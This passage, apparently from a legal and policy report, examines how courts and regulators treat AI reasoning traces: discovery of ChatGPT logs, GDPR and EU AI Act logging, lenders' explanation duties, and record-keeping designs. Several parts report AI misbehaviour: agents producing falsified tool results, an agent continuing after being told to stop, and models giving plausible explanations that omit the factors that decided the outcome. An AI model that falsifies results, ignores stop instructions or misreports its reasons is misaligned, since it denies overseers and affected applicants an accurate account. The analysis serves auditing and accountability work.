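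Wang relied on three safeguards to protect users' privacy. The sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI was removing identifiers, and a protective order restricted what the recipients could do with the data. OpenAI argued in a December 2025 memorandum that removing identifiers is a much weaker safeguard than it sounds. The process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but isn't designed to remove medical details, finances or confidential source code. Removing identifiers doesn't guarantee anonymity either. In 2006 AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them.

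OpenAI also accused Wang of inconsistency because she had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chat logs. The Times had claimed the protection that reporters have for their sources and work, but ChatGPT's users couldn't make a similar claim because they weren't parties to the case and had no chance to object.

OpenAI's best precedent was a 2010 appeal ruling that a judge had gone too far by ordering the release of thousands of wiretapped calls without limiting the order to relevant ones. On 5 January 2026 Stein decided that the ChatGPT logs were different. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* quotes his reason, which was that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. People whose phones the government taps have made no such choice, but ChatGPT users hardly expect a newspaper's lawyers to read what they type.

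Stein also held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome option or explain why she had rejected the search proposal, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026). He could overturn her rulings only if they were clearly erroneous or contrary to law, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that they were neither. Another magistrate judge could therefore probably have accepted OpenAI's proposal and also been upheld.

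### Whether "output log data" includes reasoning

It is unclear whether the orders covered reasoning traces. Wang did not define "output log data", and her May 2025 orders don't mention reasoning. OpenAI's filings describe the data as prompts and outputs. In June 2025 OpenAI told the court it was preserving "text prompts and outputs", but did not explain whether it treated reasoning traces as outputs.

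The plaintiffs' requests support both readings. The news organisations asked for user queries "paired with responses to those queries", which suggests they wanted only the text that users saw. Another group of plaintiffs asked for "the output of any Large Language Models" that related to their works. That wording covers traces, but this group later said it wanted only what the news organisations would receive.

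Whether the orders cover reasoning traces may make little difference for the 20 million conversations. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, so at most its last three months, after the release of o1, could include conversations with a reasoning model. The question matters more for the preservation order, because reasoning models were in wide use by the summer of 2025. If OpenAI thought the order did not cover their traces, it could have kept deleting them.

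### How the ordinary rules would apply to a trace

The US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party demand material that the other side possesses or controls if it is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. A federal court can order a company to hand over reasoning traces that meet these conditions without a special rule.

Suppose the customer sues the shop, believing the agent refused her refund because of her hospital stay. A trace that mentions the stay is relevant even if it is unfaithful, because relevance is a low standard that doesn't require proof of what caused the refusal. The shop could cite the hint experiments to argue that a mention in the trace doesn't show the stay caused the refusal. If the trace didn't mention the stay, the customer could cite the same experiments to argue that the omission proves little.

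Control is harder to establish when the trace is encrypted. The shop has the encrypted block but can't read it, and the provider, which can, may not have kept a copy. The customer could demand the block from the shop and send the provider a subpoena, a court-backed demand for evidence from someone outside the case. It is an open question whether a court would then make the provider decode the shop's copy. With an open-weight model, the shop controls the readable trace, so it can't claim to be unable to read it.

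Producing one trace costs almost nothing, so a company could rarely refuse on grounds of proportionality. The customer might also ask for the traces of 10,000 other refusals, to see whether the agent treated people who mentioned an illness differently. Those would be better evidence than her own trace, but they contain other customers' private information. A court could order the company to hand over a sample with the names removed and limit who reads it, as Wang did. Removing names would protect people less here than in ordinary chats, because a trace may state a health condition that the customer never mentioned.

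The shop must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be when it receives an angry letter rather than a court order. If it then lets its software delete the trace on the usual schedule, running the model again would not replace it, and the court can order measures to repair the harm to the customer's case. The court can tell a jury to presume that the trace was unfavourable to the shop only if it finds that the shop meant to deprive the customer of that evidence.

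### Privilege and expert evidence

Some relevant records, such as confidential messages between a client and a lawyer, are privileged and stay out of court. In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that privilege did not cover a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative to work on his defence and later shared the results with his lawyers.

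Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data. The protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply either, because his lawyers hadn't asked him to prepare it, though the result might have been different if they had. A company employee who asks a chatbot why the company's agent made a damaging mistake should therefore expect the other side to read the reply, unless a lawyer has arranged the inquiry.

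In *Villanueva* (September 2026), the court protected an expert witness's prompts to a model but required disclosure of the case summaries the model wrote. This resembles the usual federal rule for experts, which protects their drafts but requires them to disclose the facts and data they considered. A reasoning trace is hard to place in either category. The model writes it, as it writes a summary, but a trace often begins by restating the prompt, so disclosing it could reveal the instructions that the court meant to protect.

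### European duties to delete

By contrast, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. A trace about an identifiable customer is personal data, including any guess it contains about her health.

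The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR has exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. The first covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The second may cover a foreign lawsuit, but only where keeping the data is necessary for the claim. That is difficult to show for every conversation European users have deleted when perhaps one in 100,000 is relevant.

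Wang's order therefore put OpenAI at risk of breaching one duty or the other. On its information page, OpenAI asked whether the order violated the GDPR. It replied that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not match its privacy standards, without saying yes or no. When the continuing duty ended, OpenAI announced that it no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

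### European duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and in assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that handles refunds for headphones would not normally count as high-risk.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
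| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. An EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

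Both articles allow other EU or national law, and they name data protection law in particular, to set a different period, which reduces the conflict between the six-month minimum and the GDPR. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer than six months. A deployer that keeps personal data for longer still needs a reason that satisfies the GDPR.

Article 12 requires a record of "events" but doesn't mention a model's written reasoning. The events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article gives a detailed list only for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A hiring system could probably comply by recording when it received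 an application, which version of the model scored it, the score and whether a recruiter changed it.

A regulator could still argue that some systems must also log their reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, the reasoning showed which agents had recognised the attack as unauthorised, but the record of actions didn't. If a risk is visible only in the reasoning trace, a log without the trace may not meet Article 12's requirements. No authority has had to decide this, because the duty doesn't yet apply.

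A deployer that chooses to record traces in its automatic log may also have to keep them for at least six months, even if the Act never required it to record them. But this duty applies only to logs under the deployer's control, so a company that screens job applicants with a hosted model and receives only the answer has no trace to keep.

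## Explanations owed by law to a refused loan applicant

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant can often get reasons without suing, because US and EU law require lenders to explain certain refusals. A lender that uses a language model can pass on the reason the model wrote, but that reason may have had little influence on the decision.

### An invented refusal

In this invented case, a lender asks a language model to decide each loan application and give a reason. The model refuses one applicant and writes "insufficient income". An auditor then copies 200 old applications, changing only the postcode in each copy. The model's decision changes in 30 of the 200 pairs, and its stated reason mentions location in 2 of those 30.

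Some of the 30 changes may be random, so the auditor also needs to run unchanged applications twice and count how often the decision differs. The direction of the changes matters too. If 24 of the 30 go against the same group of postcodes, the auditor can be fairly confident that postcode has an effect, since chance would produce a split that uneven only about once in 700 tests. A split of 16 to 14 could easily be due to chance.

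*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines two quantities that help to score the rationales. Influence is whether changing a fact changes the decision, and mention is whether the explanation cites that fact. A faithful explanation mentions the fact if it had influence and leaves it out if it had none. By that standard, the lender's rationales are right about location in 172 of the 200 pairs, or 86%, because they correctly leave it out in the 170 pairs where it made no difference. The correlation between influence and mention is much less flattering:

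correlation = (2 × 170 − 28 × 0) / √(30 × 170 × 2 × 198) = 0.24

A perfect score would be 1. The lender could truthfully advertise the 86%, although its model almost never mentions location when location matters.

The 200 pairs don't show whether this applicant was refused because of her postcode. To find out, the lender has to test her own application, changing her income and postcode separately and then together, and running each version several times.

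### What a US lender has to tell her

In the United States, Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9) gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must give every principal reason, even if it is unclear to the applicant how one of them, such as the age of her car, relates to creditworthiness.

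Regulation B requires little detail beyond the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice could give "location of residence" as a reason without revealing how the model treats different postcodes. The regulation has no exception for trade secrets, but they rarely prevent a lender from complying, because it can name the principal reasons without disclosing a formula.

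The test on the applicant's own file would lead to different notices depending on the result.

| What reverses her refusal | Reason the notice should give |
|---|---|
| Higher income, but not a different postcode | Income |
| A different postcode, but not higher income | Location, and not income |
| Either change on its own | Both |
| Only the two changes together | Both |
| Neither change, even together | Another factor, which the lender still has to find |

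No regulator has approved this test. The lender also has to decide how much higher to set the income. One method the CFPB accepts for scoring systems compares the applicant with people who scored just high enough to pass, and the lender could use those people's average income. The CFPB has separate comments for scoring systems and for judgements by a person, and a language model doesn't clearly belong to either category.

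A refusal can be unlawful even if the notice explains it accurately. Postcodes can be a proxy for race, and US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race. If the lender finds that it refused the applicant because of their postcode, it would do better to reconsider the application without it than to send a notice giving "location" as the reason.

The CFPB used to address algorithms more directly. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), it warned them against ticking the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if it wasn't the real one. That form has a box for insufficient income but none for location. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*.

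The CFPB gave reduced enforcement as one reason for withdrawing the circulars and argued that non-binding guidance doesn't create substantive rights, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. If so, the withdrawal didn't take any rights away from applicants. Regulation B and the official interpretation still require lenders to give accurate reasons, but lenders have lost the clearest statement of how those rules apply to algorithms, and applicants may get less help from the CFPB in enforcing them.

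### What a European lender has to tell her

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

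Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false and asked the CJEU whether she had a right to check it.

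The CJEU held that the claimant was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must help her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A lender therefore can't comply by sending the model's full reasoning trace, even if the trace is faithful.

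The CJEU suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual test. In the invented case, the lender could write, "With the same income and debts but a postcode in another district, we would have approved your loan." This would help the applicant prepare a challenge far more than the stated reason "location of residence", which would probably satisfy Regulation B.

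Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets excused it from telling her more. Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. According to Data Protection Hub's summary, this allows the secret to be examined in closed proceedings. National law can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, which Austrian law had done. The same procedure covers other people's personal data, so the lender could show its 200 paired applications to a regulator without showing them to the applicant.

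Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when an employee makes the final decision using the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 doesn't mention trade secrets, but it allows exceptions under other EU or national law.

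It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The right and the logging duties for listed high-risk systems were both due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the logging duties to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, in a section on remedies, so an applicant could argue that the delay doesn't affect it. A lender could reply that the right depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which don't apply yet. An applicant can rely on the right with confidence only from December 2027.

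### Reasons that look right

The false information in the Austrian case was easy to question because a very good credit score doesn't fit with a refusal. A language model is much less likely to give an explanation that conflicts with the decision. After a refusal, it will usually pick something unfavourable from the application and describe it fluently.

If a refused applicant would have received the loan with the same income but another postcode, a notice that gives "insufficient income" as the reason doesn't accurately describe what the lender considered, and the explanation doesn't give the principles the lender actually applied. The reason still looks proper under all of these laws, because it is specific and easy to understand, and it matches a box on the American sample form. An employee who checks it against the application may even find that the applicant does earn less than most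 successful borrowers. The applicant might then spend months looking for better-paid work before applying again, and be refused again.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found similar problems in real models. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A separate model read a few applications and proposed factors that might affect the decisions. Software then wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers compared the approval rates for the two versions. When the decision changed within a pair, they checked whether the reasoning cited the factor as a justification. They reported a factor only if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of those cases.

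In one pair, the applications to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in one sentence about religion. The model refused one applicant, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, whose ratio was identical, on the stated ground that other signs of creditworthiness outweighed it. It did not cite religion as a reason in either response. Across all 2,500 pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

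The table shows the factors that affected loan decisions but that the models rarely or never cited.

| Factor | Models affected | Increase in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 points |
| Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 points |
| Formal writing | 2 | 3.3–4.4 points |
| Minority ethnicity, or a name suggesting it | 2 | 2.0–6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |

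All the gender and ethnicity effects favoured women and minorities, in hiring and admissions as well as in lending. Someone who checked only for bias against those groups could have missed them. A man who is refused a loan because of his sex has the same right to an accurate reason as a woman does.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair. A lender might defend a preference for formal writing, for example, but would still need to disclose the preference if it was a principal reason for a refusal. Some of the effects are also uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for only 67% of the reported biases across the three tasks. The software sometimes changed more than it was supposed to, so a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors.

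The experimenters tested the method on known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to follow them, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly set aside all the open ones. In ordinary use, it would probably miss some small effects, and so would the invented lender's audit. In 200 pairs, a difference of 3.7 points is about seven approvals, which an auditor could easily mistake for chance. The invented postcode effect is larger, at 9 points.

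Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned personal characteristics much more often than the other models, but sometimes only to dismiss them, as in loan decisions where it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The experimenters counted such remarks as mentions, so a high mention rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model's explanations identify what influenced its decisions. If postcode did change the decision, a notice that called it irrelevant would mislead the applicant more than one that left it out.

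A model's explanation can leave out the factor that most influenced its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a medical question in which a patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers about three times as much as any other factor. When the experimenters removed the information that the patient was alert and oriented, Claude changed its preferred answer from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric treatment. Its explanations never mentioned mental state. The same omission in a loan refusal would leave out the principal reason, which Regulation B requires the lender to give.

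### Holding a model to its own rules

A lender could ask its model in advance which facts should matter, and then check whether the model's decisions match its answer. The 2026 audit *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* does this for university admissions and loan defaults. It first asks a model for a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each factor to the things it affects. For loans, a model might draw arrows to default from income and existing debts, but none from postcode.

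The auditors then start a new conversation, leave out the graph and ask the model to predict individual outcomes. They change facts that should be irrelevant according to the graph and check whether the prediction changes. They also check whether the model uses information from after the outcome. For example, a debt collector's letter is strong evidence that a borrower defaulted, but no lender could have had it when deciding on the loan.

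The graphs often implied clear rules that the auditors could test, and the models' predictions frequently broke them. Neither random variation in the models' answers nor changes in the graph from one request to the next fully explained this. Even models that predicted outcomes accurately broke their own rules, and reminding a model of its graph didn't solve the problem. A lender therefore can't rely on a better model or a firmer instruction, and has to test the decisions against the graph.

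A companion paper, *Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, argues that this kind of consistency has to come before any judgement about whether a model's values are good. It calls an attractive graph that the model doesn't follow "an ornament". If a model includes postcode in its graph and then uses it, the model may be unfair, but a regulator can see the rule and object to it. If postcode is left out of the graph and the model uses it anyway, the regulator has no stated rule to object to.

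This argument is convincing for the lender's general policy, but passing the audit wouldn't show the lender what to tell a particular applicant. The graph covers the whole task and may permit a dozen factors, only one or two of which decided her case. The lender would still have to test her own application. Similarly, explanations that help predict a model's decisions on average can be wrong about one refusal.

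*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a test that focuses more on the individual decision. The model fills in a checklist or scoring sheet and then decides. The experimenters edit the sheet without changing the original input and check whether the decision changes as it should. If the lender's model has marked the applicant's income as inadequate, an auditor could change that entry to "adequate" and ask for the decision again. If the edited sheet meets the criteria for approval but the model still refuses the loan, the sheet didn't determine the decision.

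Testing every factor in every application would be expensive, so a lender has to choose which ones to test. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies how to choose the checks and the scoring so that a model does best by reporting accurately. In its hiring example, a model reports how much each of five factors influenced its answer on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.1 to the candidates' identity and 0.9 to the job requirements. A verifier checks these numbers by changing the factors, but can check only some of them. Checking only the factors that the model rates as important would fail in the invented case, because the lender would never test postcode if the model rated it at zero.

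### The comparison with loan officers

Human loan officers also give reasons that differ from what led to their decisions. A loan officer may turn down an applicant from a poor district because of a vague unease, then write "insufficient income" and sincerely believe it. It would be unfair for a lender to reject a model's explanation because of a fault it has always accepted in its staff.

The law has long faced this problem with people. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how US housing investigators sent out buyers with similar backgrounds and needs but, for example, different races, and compared what agents recommended. In a 2004 field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers treated applicants differently depending on the race their names suggested. Neither method relies on the reasons agents or employers give. Researchers now use the same design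 on language models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, matched on income and credit score, in which one name suggested a Black applicant and the other a White applicant.

When a person decides on a loan application, the CFPB requires the stated reasons to relate to the factors that person "actually reviewed". This test suits a loan officer, who may have looked at only part of the file, but it is weak for a model, which processes the whole application every time. A lender could argue that "insufficient income" is an acceptable reason because the model reviewed the applicant's income. That argument should fail, because the notice must also give the principal reasons accurately.

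The comparison with people shows that lenders shouldn't reject model-written reasons just because they can be unfaithful, but it does much less to justify sending those reasons out unchecked. A loan officer can't forget an application and judge it again with a different postcode, but a lender can rerun a model with such changes hundreds of times in an afternoon, if it has kept the exact input and can still use the same version of the model. The lender can therefore check a model's reasons far more thoroughly than those of its staff.

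An unnoticed preference also affects more applicants when it is in a model. If one of a lender's 50 loan officers dislikes certain postcodes, the other officers' customers may never deal with that officer, and colleagues may notice the odd pattern of refusals. A lender that uses one model for every application applies the same preference to all of them and has no colleagues' decisions to compare the model's with.

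Lawyers can also question a loan officer under oath about a particular refusal, as they questioned the officials who cancelled the humanities grants. The officer took part in the decision and may remember it, even if poorly. A model asked the same question later only produces another explanation from whatever records the lender gives it. If the lender wants to defend "insufficient income" as its reason, its best evidence is a test showing that a higher income would have changed the decision and a different postcode would not have.

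## Rules for products that store model reasoning

A lender that saved only its model's explanations could be unable to rerun any application it had refused. Which records a company should keep depends on who will need them, because investigators, privacy officers and refused customers want different things.

### Three views of what to keep

Investigators want complete traces because nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found the falsified tool results only after OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. Running the model again can't recover a deleted trace, because the new run writes a different one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, argues that unless the software records where each item in memory came from at the time, an auditor can later see what the memory contains but can only guess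 which item caused an action. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, claim that no agent system can be accountable without this kind of evidence. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a collection of design patterns for agents, proposes including the reasoning chain in the audit log, so that the log covers why an agent acted as well as what it did.

Privacy officers want the company to keep almost no reasoning traces. A trace can repeat facts that the answer leaves out, and it can contain a guess about someone's health that isn't recorded anywhere else. An employee can misuse a stored copy, a thief can steal it, and a court can order the company to hand it over. Storing traces definitely creates these risks, but the benefit is doubtful for simple decisions, because the trace often omits the fact that mattered and may mislead its readers.

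The customer whose refund the shop refused needs a true reason, specific enough to dispute and early enough to be useful, and someone with the power to change the decision. If the shop sent her the whole trace, she would have to search pages of text for a reason that might not be there, but if it deleted everything, it would have nothing to tell her. She can't point out that the "frequent returner" note is wrong or irrelevant unless she learns about it.

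### Where separate records help

Much of this disagreement disappears if the company keeps separate records instead of one log. A counterfactual test requires the input and the model version but not the trace, so the company can delete traces early and still give the customer a tested reason. It can also keep a list of the agent's tool calls for years at fairly low risk, if the list refers to the customer's data without copying it.

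*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats reasoning as a separate category. By its definition, a log of prompts, responses and actions records reasoning only if it also contains the plans or rationales that the agent wrote. A deployer can use the same division to set different rules for each kind of text.

Protecting private data can still conflict with keeping evidence. The exact input includes the customer's hospital stay, and removing that detail would spoil the test. She may also complain after the shop has deleted the input. In long agent tasks, the trace may be the only evidence of what an agent considered, as it was for the few agents in the Hugging Face incident that thought about alerting a human. A shop can reasonably delete refund traces after a month, but a company whose agent can alter a production database has good reason to keep complete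 traces much longer and pay to protect them.

### What the providers keep

A deployer can store only what its provider returns, which for the large hosted models is at most a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that a deployer may have to verify its identity before receiving summaries from the latest models. The deployer always learns how many reasoning tokens it has paid for.

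The provider also keeps copies for its own purposes. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* and *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and Google's *Abuse monitoring* and *Vertex AI and zero data retention*. The two Google periods date from February and April 2026.

| Service | What the provider keeps | Normal period |
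|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, abuse monitoring | Prompts, responses and data derived from them | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI Responses API | Responses that later calls can refer to | At least 30 days |
| OpenAI Conversations API | Conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic's consumer plans, if the user allows training | Conversations | Five years |
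| Google's Gemini API, abuse monitoring | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, answers that use Google Search | Prompts, context and outputs | 30 days |

The words "responses" and "outputs" don't make clear whether a provider also keeps the hidden reasoning, so a deployer concerned about this should ask the provider. The five-year period also matters to businesses, even though Anthropic's commercial and API terms exclude it. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal Claude account sends it under the consumer terms, which also cover Claude Code when it is used through such an account.

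Business customers can often arrange zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI requires customers to apply. Once OpenAI approves them, its Responses API ignores any instruction to store a response. The arrangement doesn't cover the Conversations API, and data that the model sends to another company's tools is subject to that company's rules.

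Google requires more of its customers. *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* tells them to switch off storage in each request to the Interactions API, because Google otherwise stores the prompts, responses and conversation state. Google also offers developers logs of their own calls. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, logging is on by default for the Interactions API and, in projects created since 26 October 2026, for the Generate Content API too. A company that starts a new project may therefore keep complete requests and responses without having decided to.

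The providers have found it harder to avoid keeping data from their most capable models. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began storing prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Google requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its cloud to share this data with Anthropic.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that some dangers become visible only across several interactions, such as an agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop. Under its proposed system, the customer stores the content and software looks for patterns in it. OpenAI's staff learn what type of problem the software found but can't read the text. However, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it considers this reasonably necessary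 to investigate or prevent severe risks.

By late November 2026, Anthropic had begun letting business customers hold their prompts and responses from Mythos and Fable models in their own cloud storage and keep the encryption keys, Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers must still keep 30 days of this data, and Anthropic's software scans it occasionally, for 15 minutes at a time.

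Both companies have in effect accepted the investigators' argument, but they leave the customer to store the reasoning. "Zero retention" covers only the provider's copy, and the customer may have to keep and protect a month of text it would rather delete. A party to a lawsuit could then demand that text directly from the customer.

### What standards bodies and regulators advise

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for the records that software produces about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI, which were still in development in 2025, leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. They record details such as the model's name, the number of tokens and any error. Developers can add this content, or store it elsewhere and record only a reference to it.

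*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out voluntary principles that separate the accuracy of a decision from the accuracy of its explanation. Under these principles, an explanation is accurate only if it correctly reflects how the system produced its output, so a justified refusal with an invented reason would not meet the requirement for explanation accuracy.

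In *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute advise organisations to explain the reasons for an outcome, which data they used, who is responsible and how to obtain a human review. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed the UK's rules on automated decisions. EU data protection authorities adopted guidelines on such decisions in 2018. Under these guidelines, companies should explain their criteria simply but don't have to explain the full algorithm. A human reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the result; McDonald read the reasons for the cancelled humanities grants carefully but lacked that authority.

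International standards deal more directly with logs. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on managing AI systems, includes a control under which an organisation should keep event logs at least while a system is in use. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. The American, British and European guidance all predates models that write long reasoning traces, so deployers have to work out for themselves how it applies to such models.

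### A record of facts

The design below takes its basic record format from published work on agent logs. It separates metadata from content, as OpenTelemetry does by default. The labels, reading rights, retention periods and bans on reuse are proposals.

For each decision, the shop's software should record:

- the time, and the versions of the model, the instructions and the returns policy;
- every tool call, with a reference to its result;
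- any rule that ordinary code applied;
- the decision;
- any person who approved it, and whether that person changed anything.

The reference can be a hash, a short string that software calculates from a piece of content and that changes if the content changes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a format in which most fields are identifiers, labels and hashes, and the content stays in a separate store. If someone later produces a copy of the customer's order, the shop can calculate its hash and check whether it matches the one in the record. If the content is a short phrase such as "frequent returner", anyone with access to the record can guess the phrase, hash the guess and compare it with the stored hash. The shop can prevent this by adding a secret value to the content before it calculates the hash.

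If each record includes the hash of the one before it, nobody can alter an old record without breaking the chain. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But a chain can also preserve a record that was false when written, so the order system, not the agent, should write the record of an order.

When a shop's software records why a return was refused, it can state the rule as a fact if ordinary code applied it by comparing the purchase and return dates. If the model read the policy and used its discretion, the software can truthfully record only that the model retrieved version 12 of the policy and then refused the return. If the model itself fills in a "rule applied" field with "30-day window", the shop has only stored another rationale from the model.

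### Labels for the model's own words

The shop should separately store everything the model writes about its reasons. Each text needs a label giving the model that wrote it, the time, the prompt that produced it and whether it came before or after the decision. The label should also show whether the text is a trace, a summary, a progress update or a requested explanation. In the humanities case, such a label would have shown McDonald that the "DEI Rationale" came from ChatGPT in response to one vague question.

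Anthropic's reasoning summaries and progress updates normally look alike, so a deployer can't always tell which it has received. In that case, the accurate label for both is "summary or progress update". A newer setting, which Anthropic still describes as a beta, returns text only for the progress updates. A deployer that uses it can label them correctly but receives no reasoning summaries.

People often copy a reason without the information around it, as Fox did when he built his spreadsheets. So the shop's export function should put the label in the same cell as the reason, for example "Written by a model after the decision; not tested". Someone could still delete the label, but only deliberately.

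### Access, redaction and reuse

The software should redact the trace after the model has answered and before the trace enters long-term storage. It replaces names, addresses and medical details with placeholders that preserve the category. For example, "she was in hospital" becomes "[health detail]", so an investigator can still see that the trace mentioned a health detail and consider testing its effect. The company also has to limit who can read the redacted trace, because redaction misses some inferences about the person.

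The shop can't redact the exact input without changing the test, so it should instead encrypt it, allow only a few named investigators to open it, and record each time they do. The provider's encrypted reasoning blocks have no use once a conversation has ended, so the shop should delete them then. It should also remove them from any log it shares, because Panfilov and colleagues were able to read such blocks. On its newest models, Anthropic accepts a block only from the account that produced it or from a linked one. This should make a leaked block less useful to a stranger, but it doesn't help with older models.

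A person should review a rationale, or a test should confirm it, before it enters an agent's memory, another model's prompt or training data. Otherwise an untested reason for one refusal can help cause the next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar gate for memory, in which software records the source and author of each new note and admits only notes that have a known source or have passed a test. For example, the note "Returned three items since May" could be admitted after a check against the order system. The note "Asks for refunds outside the window" should wait for human review because it generalizes about the customer's habits from one case.

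*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes recording the task, inputs, permissions and result when one agent hands work to another. Software can then check that the second agent received no more permissions than the first had. When the shop's agent passes a case to the escalation model, the inputs would leave out the first agent's reason.

### The refund agent's records

Suppose the shop accepts complaints for 90 days after a decision. It could divide its records as follows.

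| Record | Purpose | Readers | Kept for | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the decision | Establish what happened | Support staff and auditors | Two years | Complaints, audits, finding similar cases |
| Exact input, encrypted | Rerun the decision | Two named investigators | 90 days | Counterfactual tests |
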